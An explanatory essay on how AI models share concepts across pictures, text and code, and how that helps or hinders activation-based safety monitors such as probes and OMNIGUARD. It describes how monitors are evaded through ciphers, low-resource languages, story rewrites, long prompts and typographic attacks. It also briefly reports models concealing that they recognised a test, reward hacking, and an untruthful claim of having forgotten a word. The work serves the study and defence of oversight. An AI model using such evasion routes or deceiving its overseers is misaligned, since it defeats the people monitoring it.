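# Concepts that AI models share across pictures, text and symbols: a help and a hazard for oversight

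## What it means for a model to share a concept across pictures, text and symbols

An AI model shares a concept across pictures, text and symbols when the same internal representation responds to the concept in more than one of these forms. For example, in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, a component that researchers labelled "eyes" responds to the eyes in a face drawn with keyboard characters, the eyes in a face written as drawing code, and prose about eyes in several languages. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) described this component, and similar ones for mouths, ears, dogs and cats, in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short research notes from Anthropic.

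Shared concepts matter for AI oversight because safety work increasingly involves reading, and sometimes changing, what happens inside a model. If a model represents a harmful concept the same way in a photograph, a sentence and a piece of code, one detector might catch it in all three. But a picture might then also trigger any response that a sentence can.

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video. A surface is any form in which content can reach a model. One modality can include many surfaces. English prose, French prose, Python code and a face drawn with slashes and @ signs, for example, are all text.

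### Reading a concept from a list of numbers

A language model receives text as a sequence of integers, each standing for a token, which is a word or part of one. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model receives nothing else, so it can only infer from that sequence that one character sits directly above another on the page. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information but opaque to human readers, so people need a method to interpret them.

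Most methods assume that a network represents a concept as a direction, a vector in the space of possible activations. In a simplified example where activations have only three numbers, the direction for "eye" might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). An activation's score is its dot product with this direction, found by multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the results. A sentence about eyes that produces the activation (2, 1, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Code that draws a face produces (0, 5, 4) and scores 3.2. A sentence about income tax produces (3, 4, 0.5) and scores 2.2. A detector with a threshold of 2.5 flags any input that scores higher, so it flags the sentence about eyes and the drawing code but not the tax sentence.

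The sentence about eyes and the drawing have quite different activations overall. They agree only along one direction, which is all a shared concept requires. A detector can still miss a shared concept. An engineer who tuned the threshold on sentences alone might have chosen 3.4, and the drawing would have fallen below it.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, usually with labelled examples, to detect a concept. Similar tools can estimate quantities. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe to activations from an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it recovered the number of characters so far in a line of text with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. They then found that the model stores the count along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, rather than along a straight line. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it gives much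 less evidence about the form in which the model uses it.

The simplest way to obtain a direction for a concept is to average the model's activations on examples that contain the concept and subtract the average on examples that lack it. Safety researchers often use the refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean activations on requests a model refuses and on requests it accepts.

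Researchers can also change what a model does by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, which is called steering. Adding −4 times the "eye" direction to (2, 1, 3) gives (−0.4, 1, −0.2), which scores −0.4, and all later layers then compute from the altered numbers. If the output changes in the way the direction's label suggests it should, the direction probably plays a part in producing that output, which a probe's accuracy cannot establish.

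Probes look for a concept that somebody has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for many at once, without labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied the method to the model Claude 3 Sonnet, write the reconstruction of an activation x as

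x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … ,

where c is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature on this input. The strength comes from a dot product and a cut-off, f(x) = max(0, w·x + b). If w is the "eye" direction from the example and b is −2.5, the feature has strength 1.1 on the sentence about eyes, 0.7 on the drawing and 0 on the tax sentence, so the threshold is built in. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, and the penalty drives most features to zero on any one input. A person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and gives it a name. "Eyes" is a name of this kind, an interpretation that further tests can support or undermine.

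Researchers turned to such dictionaries largely because single neurons, the network's own units, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Work from autumn 2026 disputes how much they do so. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

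### Two designs for taking in pictures

Much of the evidence on shared concepts comes from joint embedding models, of which CLIP is the best known. These models map a whole image to one vector and a whole text to another in a common space. Training on pairs of images and captions moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart. The model doesn't generate text, so users classify a picture by comparing its vector with those of several candidate captions and picking the closest. Researchers have found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to both images and text with similar meanings. However, the vectors for whole images and whole texts occupy separate regions of the common space, which is known as the modality gap.

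The other design starts with a language model and adds image input. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, often a very small network, converts those vectors to the size of the language model's token vectors, and the results enter the model as image tokens alongside the text. A vision-language model is any model that takes both images and text, and most conversational ones work roughly this way.

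*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 encodes an image. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, and the model pools these 4,096 patches into 256 image tokens. The image tokens then pass with the text through 34 layers, where each activation has 2,560 numbers. Since image and word tokens go through the same layers, one can score the activations of both against the same direction.

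The projector does not necessarily translate an image into words for the language model. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, tested this in an extreme case, joining a language model trained only on text to a vision encoder trained only on images. The only part that had learned from both was the projector between them, a single linear layer trained to produce captions. The words closest to the projector's output fitted the image no better than words closest to random vectors, scoring 19.17 against 19.22 on a standard measure of fit between image and text. The model's finished captions scored 23.62.

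The translation happened further in, mostly in neurons between layers 5 and 10 of 28. These neurons activated on particular content in the image, such as horses, and raised the probability of related words. Switching off 6,400 of the top-scoring neurons cut the probability of the caption's first noun by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it.

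Gemma 3 seems to join pictures and text deeper in the network. Yang and colleagues found features that encode both how a thing looks and what it means only from about layer 20 onwards, with earlier features mostly confined to one modality. They examined one model, and people identified and grouped the features by hand, so the layer may differ in other models. The depths in the two studies are also hard to compare because the methods differed. Both studies do place the joining of pictures and words inside the language model, so the choice of layer matters for a detector meant to work on both. A probe on an early layer might detect a concept well in text but fail to detect it in pictures.

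### Faces and dogs drawn in text

The work behind the "eyes" feature, which Tarng and colleagues published in October 2025, used pictures written as text, with no image tokens. Some were ASCII art, which is drawn with ordinary characters, and others were SVG, a format that describes a picture as code. One line of SVG might specify a black circle with its centre and radius, which a web browser then draws. The researchers had Claude generate smiley faces in both formats and removed every comment or description that might name the face or its parts. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku to see which features activated. For more complex drawings, they used the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the version before it was trained to act as an assistant.

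In the character-drawn face, the eyes were @ signs. An @ on its own does not activate the "eyes" feature, so the feature is probably not just a detector for a symbol often used as an eye. The researchers looked for the least context that would activate it. In the character drawing, the top two lines of the head were enough: an underscore, a forehead marked with slashes, and then the two @ signs. In SVG, one circle for the outline of the face was enough. When the researchers gave the model a complete yellow face but moved the eyes to a point before it in the text, the activation disappeared.

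That result arises because the activation at a given token can depend only on the text up to that point. If the code draws an eye before the face, the eye is still just a circle when the model processes it. The feature tracks what a shape represents given the code so far, so the order of the code matters in a way it would not for a person looking at the finished drawing.

It is less clear how much the details of a shape matter. Tarng and colleagues describe the "eyes" feature in Haiku as sensitive to the colour of the circles, the overall size of the SVG and the number of characters in each line, but later they call the features in both models quite resilient to changes of colour or radius. Perhaps colour matters only when there is little other context, but they give no measurements that would settle this.

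An SVG drawing of a dog activated features for many body parts, several of which also activated on the face drawn in text characters. The activations were strongest in the right places, but the "eyes" feature also activated somewhat on the ears and nose. The researchers compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds, because once the code has established that the drawing is of an animal, later shapes tend to activate features for animal body parts.

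The "mouth and lips" feature was even less accurate. In the original code, it was correctly most active on one of the dog's jowls and faded quickly on the tail, even though the code draws the tail with the same kind of curve. When the researchers moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the circles for the eyes, the feature became most active on the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle, and stayed highly active throughout the collar's code and into the bell's. A rounded red rectangle near the eyes could well be a mouth in another drawing. Tarng and colleagues leave open whether the collar's shape or its position caused the mistake.

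A drawing made by a person produced the opposite error. Its code defined the nose before the eyes, and no nose features activated. When the researchers moved the nose line below the code for the eyes, a nose feature activated. A monitor relying on these features would raise a false alarm at the collar and miss the nose. Reordering lines of code was enough to cause either error, and it need not change the finished picture much.

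The steering experiments bear more directly on whether the concept is shared, because the researchers found the features by looking at plain sentences about smiles, eyes or cats, then used them to change what the model drew in code. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a smiley face, without labels, and asked for a similar drawing. Without steering, the model copied the face with its smile slightly lower. When they steered negatively on a feature labelled "say smile", it drew a frown, and halfway between those two settings it drew a straight mouth. Negative steering on the same feature also turned the smile of the character-drawn face into a frown. Steering positively on "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle in the original's simple style.

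The researchers call "say smile" a motor feature because its main effect is to raise the probability of particular words in the output. Motor features worked better for steering than perceptual features, which activate when the concept is present in the input. The feature that best detects a smile may therefore be a poor tool for removing one. If the same holds for harmful concepts, detection and correction would need separate tests in each of pictures, text and symbols.

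Tarng and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes for a few minutes at a lab meeting. That caution is warranted because they give examples without reporting how many drawings they tried or how many features failed to carry over, and nearly all the concepts are concrete objects. They had not yet studied how the model gets from characters to concepts. All the material in the study is text, including the drawings, so it does not show that Claude represents an eye in a photograph the same way.

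### From text to photographs

Evidence on photographs comes from the older study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The autoencoders' training data contained no images, yet some of the features responded to images.

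Their best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They fed the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and for each one this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. A picture of the bridge activated it too. Some features fired strongly on many images whatever they showed, so the researchers excluded features that were also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of those that remained, the bridge feature ranked first, followed by two for places and telephone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. Pictures evidently have a large effect on the activations beyond what they share with text.

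Two other features are closer to what a safety monitor would look for. One activates on code with security vulnerabilities, and it also activated on images of people bypassing security measures. Another activates on discussions of backdoors, hidden ways into a computer system. It also responded to images of hidden cameras and concealed audio recorders, to advertisements for software that secretly logs keystrokes, and to a picture of jewellery with a USB drive inside. These images have little in common visually, but they share something close to the idea of covert access, which is more abstract than an eye or a bridge.

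Both features also influenced what the model wrote. When the researchers fixed the vulnerability feature at five times its highest observed value, the model introduced a memory error into a program that it otherwise wrote correctly. Raising the backdoor feature led it to write a backdoor. These tests used text. They show that features which respond to pictures affect the model's code, but they don't show whether a picture alone would activate those features strongly enough to do the same.

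Templeton and colleagues see a reason for optimism in the features' response to images, which are very different from anything the autoencoders were trained on. They checked specificity on text by asking another Claude model to rate about a thousand activations of each of four features, and strong activations nearly always matched the label. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. Sensitivity determines how much harmful content a monitor misses, and there is no sensitivity figure for images. The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Failing to find an image-responsive feature for a concept therefore does not show that the model lacks one.

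### Detecting and correcting from the inside

Oversight here means detecting harmful requests and states from a model's activations, and correcting them. A harmful request comes from outside the model, such as a user asking for help with a fraud, while a harmful state arises in the model as it works. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task to earn a high score. The probes detect it from a signal that accompanies the behaviour.

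The usual alternative is to read what a model writes, including its written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects this to catch less as models improve, because more of their reasoning will go unwritten. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a system that turns activations into plain descriptions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions pointed to cases where the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its answer.

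Templeton and colleagues tried to detect and correct an untruthful answer. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and the model replied that it had, although its architecture does not allow this. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When they fixed that feature at twice its maximum, the model repeated the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. They tested this on a single prompt, and they caution that a model can represent lying without lying. They do not claim to have shown that any feature is useful for safety in practice.

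Nearly all these tools have to learn from data. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors need a dictionary or labelled examples, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. When the data is text, a tool's value for a photograph or a recording depends on how much the model shares between them. Research on that question supports three positions. The first is that sharing helps oversight, because a detector or correction developed on one kind of input can work on others it was not prepared for. The second is that sharing harms oversight, because an attacker can use the least defended kind of input to reach the same concepts and the behaviour that follows from them. The third is that sharing is too partial to do either fully, since a concept's representations may overlap across kinds of input in some layers and for some concepts, but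 differ enough elsewhere to defeat both a detector and an attack.

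## The case that shared concepts make monitoring easier

Language models can often understand languages and formats that their safety training doesn't cover, because the examples that teach them to refuse harmful requests are less varied than the rest of their training data. A model may therefore refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in Zulu, in a simple cipher or as words in a picture. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) set out to detect requests that get through this way.

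A common defence is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests as harmful or harmless. Guard models have gaps in their training too, so a guard may be unable to read a cipher that the model it protects can read. In Verma and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama Guard 3 was right 82% of the time in languages with plentiful training data, 76% in languages with little, and 25% in ciphers.

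A probe on the model's own activations should have less of a problem. To get a useful answer, an attacker needs the model to understand the request, and whatever the model has understood must be somewhere in its activations. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) ask whether the model already knows that the content is harmful. They add that an external filter works only with inputs and outputs, which an outside attacker can see, unlike the activations. This advantage is limited because an attacker can still change the activations by rewording the request.

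For one probe to work across languages and other forms of input, the model also has to represent a concept similarly in each. If a model represented harm along one direction in English and an unrelated one in Zulu, a probe trained on English would be useless for Zulu, and every form of input would need its own training data. Shared concepts would remove most of that work, because a probe trained on a few forms of input would work on the rest. The probe would also need almost no extra computing, because the model computes the activations anyway. The step most open to doubt is whether the representations are similar enough for one probe to work on all of them.

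### Choosing a layer with the U-Score

OMNIGUARD is a small classifier that reads activations from a single layer. To choose the layer, Verma and colleagues measured how similarly each layer represents the same content in two forms. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of an input to get one vector, then compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For N English sentences e and their translations l, the U-Score (short for universality score) of a layer is

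U = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ).

The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its own translation. The second is the average similarity between a sentence and the translation of a different sentence.

Suppose a layer represents "The cat is asleep" as (1, 0) and "The bus is late" as (0, 1), and their French translations as (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product. Each sentence scores 0.8 with its own translation and 0.6 with the other sentence's translation, so the U-Score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The subtraction matters because at some layers all activations might point in nearly the same direction. If matching pairs averaged 0.95 and mismatched pairs 0.93, the U-Score would be only 0.02, even though translations would on average be very similar to their originals.

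For text, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B with sentences in 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers. The score for natural languages peaked at layer 57 of 81, while ciphers scored much lower at every layer. For images, they compared pictures with captions in Molmo-7B, a vision-language model, and chose layer 22 of 28. Molmo wrote the captions, which may have made the match look closer than human-written captions would. For audio, they compared recordings with transcripts in LLaMA-Omni 8B and chose layer 21 of 32. All three layers are well past the middle, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 joins pictures and text only from about layer 20 of 34.

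The U-Score compares whole activations, but for a probe to work, they only have to match along the direction it uses. A layer could score well because it represents sentence topics similarly in every language, yet represent harm differently in each. It could also score badly even though the direction for harm is shared. Choosing a layer therefore requires testing it on harmful requests.

Verma and colleagues compared classifiers trained on different layers, using four sets of text. The classifier on layer 57, which the U-Score picked, was right 73% of the time on average, against 64% for layer 10, 68% for layer 75 and 59% for the last layer. But they compared it with only these three layers, so the test can't show that the U-Score does better than training a classifier on every layer and keeping the best, which would also take little compute. They report no similar test for images or audio.

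### Results in 73 languages

The text classifier is a neural network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units. The researchers started with 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful, and translated them into the other languages and ciphers. They trained the classifier on 37 of the 73, or about 103,000 examples, and compared it with eleven guard models on thirteen benchmarks. The table shows the percentage each classified correctly, for OMNIGUARD and its two closest rivals.

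| | Languages with plentiful data | Languages with little data | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | 88.3 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| PolyGuard | 94.5 | 79.2 | 21.3 |
| AegisGuard (Defensive) | 88.1 | 76.3 | 83.2 |

PolyGuard, trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, does better than OMNIGUARD in languages with plentiful training data. OMNIGUARD does better in languages with little data, where the argument from shared concepts predicts an advantage. The OMNIGUARD abstract reports an improvement of 11.57% over the strongest baseline, but that figure is the margin over PolyGuard in percentage points. The defensive version of AegisGuard is a stronger baseline, only about 5.1 points behind OMNIGUARD on average across the same thirteen benchmarks.

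The results on unseen languages are better evidence of sharing. OMNIGUARD was right 81.9% of the time on the 36 languages and ciphers missing from its training data, only three points below its average over all 73 on the same benchmarks. A version of PolyGuard that the researchers fine-tuned on the 37 languages in OMNIGUARD's training data reached 75.1%.

Most of these figures are weak evidence about false alarms, however, because nine of the thirteen benchmarks seem to contain only harmful items. A classifier that flags everything would get a perfect score on such a benchmark. One of the guard models, a Llama-based classifier from the HarmBench project, flagged almost nothing, and it scored below 1% on those nine but between 39% and 50% on the other four. On those four, which seem to include harmless items, OMNIGUARD scored between 69% and 77%, and PolyGuard scored about 1.5 to 3 points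 higher on each. The comparison of layers used the same four benchmarks, so the evidence that layer 57 is a good choice doesn't have this problem.

The cipher results are hard to interpret for the same reason. OMNIGUARD's accuracy in a language generally rose and fell with Llama's ability to tell positive from negative sentences in it, which supports the idea that the monitor can use what the model understands. But OMNIGUARD could detect harm fairly accurately even where Llama's judgements of sentiment were close to guessing. The activations may contain information that the model cannot use in its answers, or the classifier may tend to flag text that looks strange. AegisGuard's high score on ciphers raises the same doubt.

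A smaller experiment tested a classifier trained only on English. The researchers rewrote equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts as Python code, and the classifier was right about half the time, no better than chance. With fewer than five examples of each kind of code attack, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%, while most of the guard models improved slowly. That score may overstate how well the classifier detects harm, because the harmful texts came from a collection of instructions and the harmless ones from a collection of online comments. The classifier could have learned to tell those two sources apart instead.

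### Pictures and speech

The image and audio versions of OMNIGUARD are separate classifiers on separate models. Verma and colleagues trained the image classifier on 3,024 harmful image-query pairs and 517 harmless ones, and the audio classifier on synthetic speech made from the English training examples. Their results suggest that a layer where a model represents different modalities similarly is a good place for a monitor. The results do not show that a probe trained on text works on pictures without further training, because the researchers did not test the text classifier on pictures.

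OMNIGUARD's image classifier caught 88.3% of the items across eleven test sets. The 20.44% gain over the strongest baseline reported in the abstract appears only when all eleven sets are pooled. On the six sets that pair a picture with a query, OMNIGUARD led the best baseline, VLMGuard, by 6.7 points (95.4% to 88.7%). On the five sets of pictures containing altered or encoded text, it led Llama Guard 3 Vision by 5.4 points. Each baseline did well on one group and badly on the other, so neither has a high overall average. A monitor that works on both kinds of picture is valuable, but someone who needs to cover only one kind would gain much less than 20 points.

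The paper describes all of these image sets as harmful, so the figures measure how many attacks the classifier catches but not how many harmless pictures it would flag. There is some reason to worry about false alarms, since 85% of its training examples were harmful. All the harmless ones came from a single benchmark of visual questions, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise that benchmark. The same 517 examples were also used to choose the layer.

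On speech, OMNIGUARD averaged 93.1% over nine test sets, about as high as its scores on English text. The researchers knew of no other classifier for harmful audio to compare it with. The same synthesiser produced the training speech and much of the test speech, so recordings of real people might be harder to classify. The speech classifier scored lowest, 82%, on the only test set that seems to include harmless items. The text classifier scored 93% on that set.

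OMNIGUARD's speed is much less open to dispute. It took 0.04 seconds to classify a set of 520 harmful prompts, averaged over five languages, while the fastest guard model took 4.85 seconds, about 120 times as long. OMNIGUARD's time excludes the main model's own processing, which is fair when that model has to read the request anyway. OMNIGUARD needs access to the main model's activations, so the company running a closed model could add it, but an outside user could not.

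### Wording and intent

Shared concepts help with monitoring only if probes detect harm itself, and critics argue that probes mostly detect wording that tends to go with harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on collections of harmful and harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95% too. On new collections, the probes' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero.

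The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the prompts with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to 83% to 100%. Evidently the probes had learned to associate a certain style of request with harm, probably because style was enough to separate the collections they were trained on.

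The models themselves did far better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was safe, the models were right at least 96% of the time on four of the same collections. This supports the claim that the model contains the relevant information, and shows that a probe can miss that information even when it reads the model's activations.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on data in which wording is a poor guide to harm. The 450 prompts come from XSTest, a benchmark whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as "killing" in a question about a computer process and in one about a person. Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On kinds of prompt left out of training,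 probes on four models scored between 0.88 and 0.93. The best classifier that used only the text scored 0.73, so the probes were clearly using more than the words.

Much of that advantage disappeared on prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. A service that blocked everything the probes flagged would reject roughly a third of these benign requests, many of which may come from people with good reasons to ask, such as nurses or security engineers.

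The threshold did not carry over either. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts scored lower overall. If scores shift this much between two sets of text prompts, they could easily shift as much between text and pictures, or between English and a language the probe was not trained on.

### When a new threshold is enough

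However, recalibrating a probe is easy. An engineer needs some labelled examples from the new surface but changes only one number, the threshold, without training a new probe or changing the model. Tsatsos recommends doing this for every new dataset. Much of the benefit of shared concepts would remain, since an engineer could train one probe and give it a different threshold for each surface.

Whether that works depends on how the scores have changed. Suppose harmful text scores 3 to 5 on a probe and harmless text scores 0 to 2, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. If harmful pictures score 1.5 to 2.4 and harmless pictures score −1 to 1, the old threshold misses every harmful picture, but a threshold of 1.2 separates the two groups. If harmless pictures also score between 1.5 and 2.4, no threshold separates them, and lowering it to catch more harmful pictures also flags more harmless ones.

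Benign requests on sensitive subjects often produce this second situation. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a test of 70 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For one Llama model, a threshold set on broader data blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. A harmful request could score higher than its harmless partner but lower than harmless requests in other pairs, so a single threshold that caught more harmful requests could also block more harmless ones.

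Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found the same problem with requests worded like jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). They tested Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, on both harmful and harmless requests of this kind. For each of 15 models, they added the share of harmful requests that the monitor missed to the share of harmless ones that it flagged. The totals were between 0.78 and 0.96, where a coin flip would give 1. Moving the threshold would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other.

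A threshold calibrated on suitable data can still produce more false alarms than intended. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) chose thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe responses. On the test data, one probe flagged 19% of safe responses, while Qwen3Guard, a guard model, flagged 5.6%. If one response in a thousand were harmful, a 19% rate would mean about 190 false alarms for every harmful response.

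The reply is therefore right about the cost but covers only part of the problem. Overlapping scores call for a better probe, and one promising method uses the finding that models judge harm well when asked. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes adding a 29-token classification instruction after the user's request and training the probe on the activation at the end of that instruction. This consistently improved detection on benchmarks not used to train the probe. It takes about as much computation as an ordinary probe, since the model can reuse its processing of the request. The instruction seems to make the model's judgement available at a position where the probe can read it.

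### Activation monitors against ordinary classifiers

A monitor that reads a model's activations also needs some advantage over classifiers that don't. Mishra and colleagues compared probes with classifiers built on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. They trained both on the same examples and tested them on requests reworded to hide which ones were harmful. With 2,000 examples of each class, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.81 and the equivalent embedding classifier reached 0.79, while more complex versions of the two tied. With 500 examples, the embedding classifier did better.

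The probe's one clear advantage over the embedding classifier was on harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive justification. Its AUC there was 0.11 higher, and it was ahead in all 15 models, but it needed the full 2,000 examples of each class. Probes were also much better at passing harmless instructions that contained a violent or criminal-sounding word. But at the threshold that worked for those instructions, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

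The position of the probe also matters. Those results come from the last token of the request, where activations are a fairly weak guide to whether the particular model will refuse. Just before the reply begins, Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same number of false alarms. But the monitor largely followed the model's decision to refuse, and it did no better than a refusal direction. Part of the gain also came from refusals and evasions that the researchers' automatic labels had counted as answers. A monitor that follows the model's decision to refuse cannot catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer. This is a serious weakness on an unfamiliar surface, where the model may understand a request but have no tendency to refuse it.

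These comparisons do little to weaken the case for shared concepts, because they used text, mostly in English. Ordinary classifiers do best on such text because they have trained on plenty of similar material. If the argument for shared concepts is right, a monitor inside the model should do better where ordinary classifiers have little training, and OMNIGUARD's lead in languages with little data fits that. A fair test on pictures would train a probe and an independent image classifier on the same examples, then compare them at the same rate of false alarms. OMNIGUARD's test sets don't allow this.

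The evidence that probes need less computing is much more consistent. Guan and colleagues compared probes with guard models on responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Qwen3Guard was slightly more accurate on complete responses, with an AUC of 0.996 against 0.982 for the best probe, but it needed about 760,000 times as much additional computing as a probe that averages scores over a moving window. When monitoring responses as they were being written, the moving-window probe caught 91% of the harmful ones and flagged 1.7% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 95% of the harmful ones, usually earlier in the response, but flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. Khatri and colleagues' probe has 12.6 million parameters and runs in under a millisecond. It scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter guard model WildGuard on one benchmark and lower on another, though Khatri and colleagues took WildGuard's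 scores from other papers.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The best results came from using the probe for clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Gemini, although the error bars were wide.

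Their work also shows that a probe can fail on a new surface simply because of how it combines scores across tokens. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, most likely because a few harmful tokens barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands. The chosen probe, which averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, missed only 3%, even though its training data contained no long prompts. How a probe combines scores may matter just as much for a picture, where the harmful part could occupy a few of several hundred image tokens. Deliberate evasion was harder to fix. The chosen probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

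Anthropic also combines the two kinds of monitor. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a 4-billion-parameter guard model needs about 8 billion. Their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly as good at stopping jailbreaks as a guard model made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. Two guard models' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the guard model's, which suggests that the activations supply information that a guard model misses in the text.

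In the version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe monitors every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a guard model, and the final decision gives the two scores roughly equal weight. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the guard model, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. Because the guard model provides a second check, the probe can have a fairly high rate of false alarms. If its threshold is somewhat too low for a new surface, the system uses extra computing before users start to lose answers. A threshold that is too high is still dangerous, because the guard model never receives the requests that the probe misses.

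## The case that shared concepts give attackers more ways in

If many kinds of input can activate the same concept inside a model, an attacker can choose whichever is easiest. The case against shared concepts combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that attackers will use the kind of input on which a monitor is weakest, so good average performance offers little protection. The second is that content in one kind of input can override content in another, as when a written label changes how a model classifies a photograph. The third is that if oversight relies on a single shared direction, a person who finds a way around it with one kind of input has found a way around it with all of them.

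### Words that override pictures

The evidence on overriding starts with CLIP, the joint embedding model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described single neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to a subject in very different visual forms. One responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings of the character, and to a picture of the word "spider". The researchers compared it with a neuron found in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Inception v1, an older image classifier, had a neuron for faces that hardly responded to drawings of faces or to text.

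The text in these experiments was always part of a picture. CLIP has a separate encoder for captions, but Goh and colleagues focused on the image encoder, which apparently learned to read while being trained to match pictures with captions.

Because the neurons reacted so strongly to written words, the researchers stuck misleading labels on ordinary objects. The technology news site The Decoder reported that CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod. Another neuron, which the researchers associate with finance, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". OpenAI describes activating this neuron to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Researchers call such tricks typographic attacks.

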